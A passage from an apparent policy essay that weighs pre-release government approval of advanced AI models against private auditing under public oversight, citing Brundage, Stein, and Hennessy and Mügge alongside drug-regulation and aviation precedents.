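The study describes common practice and doesn't measure whether it works. Governments may have chosen sensibly, or they may have taken over checks after a scandal without improving them. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened in aviation, one of the sectors with heavy public involvement, though the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

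The argument for requiring approval before release doesn't depend on that study. If officials wrongly hold back a safe model for three months, the public gets its benefits three months late, but if they approve a dangerous one, nobody may be able to undo the harm. According to Brundage and colleagues, American law made approval compulsory before a drug could be sold only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the thalidomide tragedy led to further requirements.

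Approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A delay does more harm if the model would have helped to cure diseases or repair security flaws, and officials could become a bottleneck, as the Congo Basin's forest administrations did. Approval before sale also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so officials would have to step in before a developer gave a powerful model tools and let it work unsupervised.

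Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public oversight. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts, and they don't want any single institution to hold too much power over AI. Stein and colleagues also want private auditors with a public authority above them. The two groups differ mainly over who should run the deepest tests.

Governments would still need their own expertise if testing were private. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists who studied how the EU delegates technical rules for AI to standards bodies, argue that such rules are too political for governments to give up control. To control the people who write a test, officials need to be able to judge it. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, far more than the EU's AI Office has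 assigned to AI safety.
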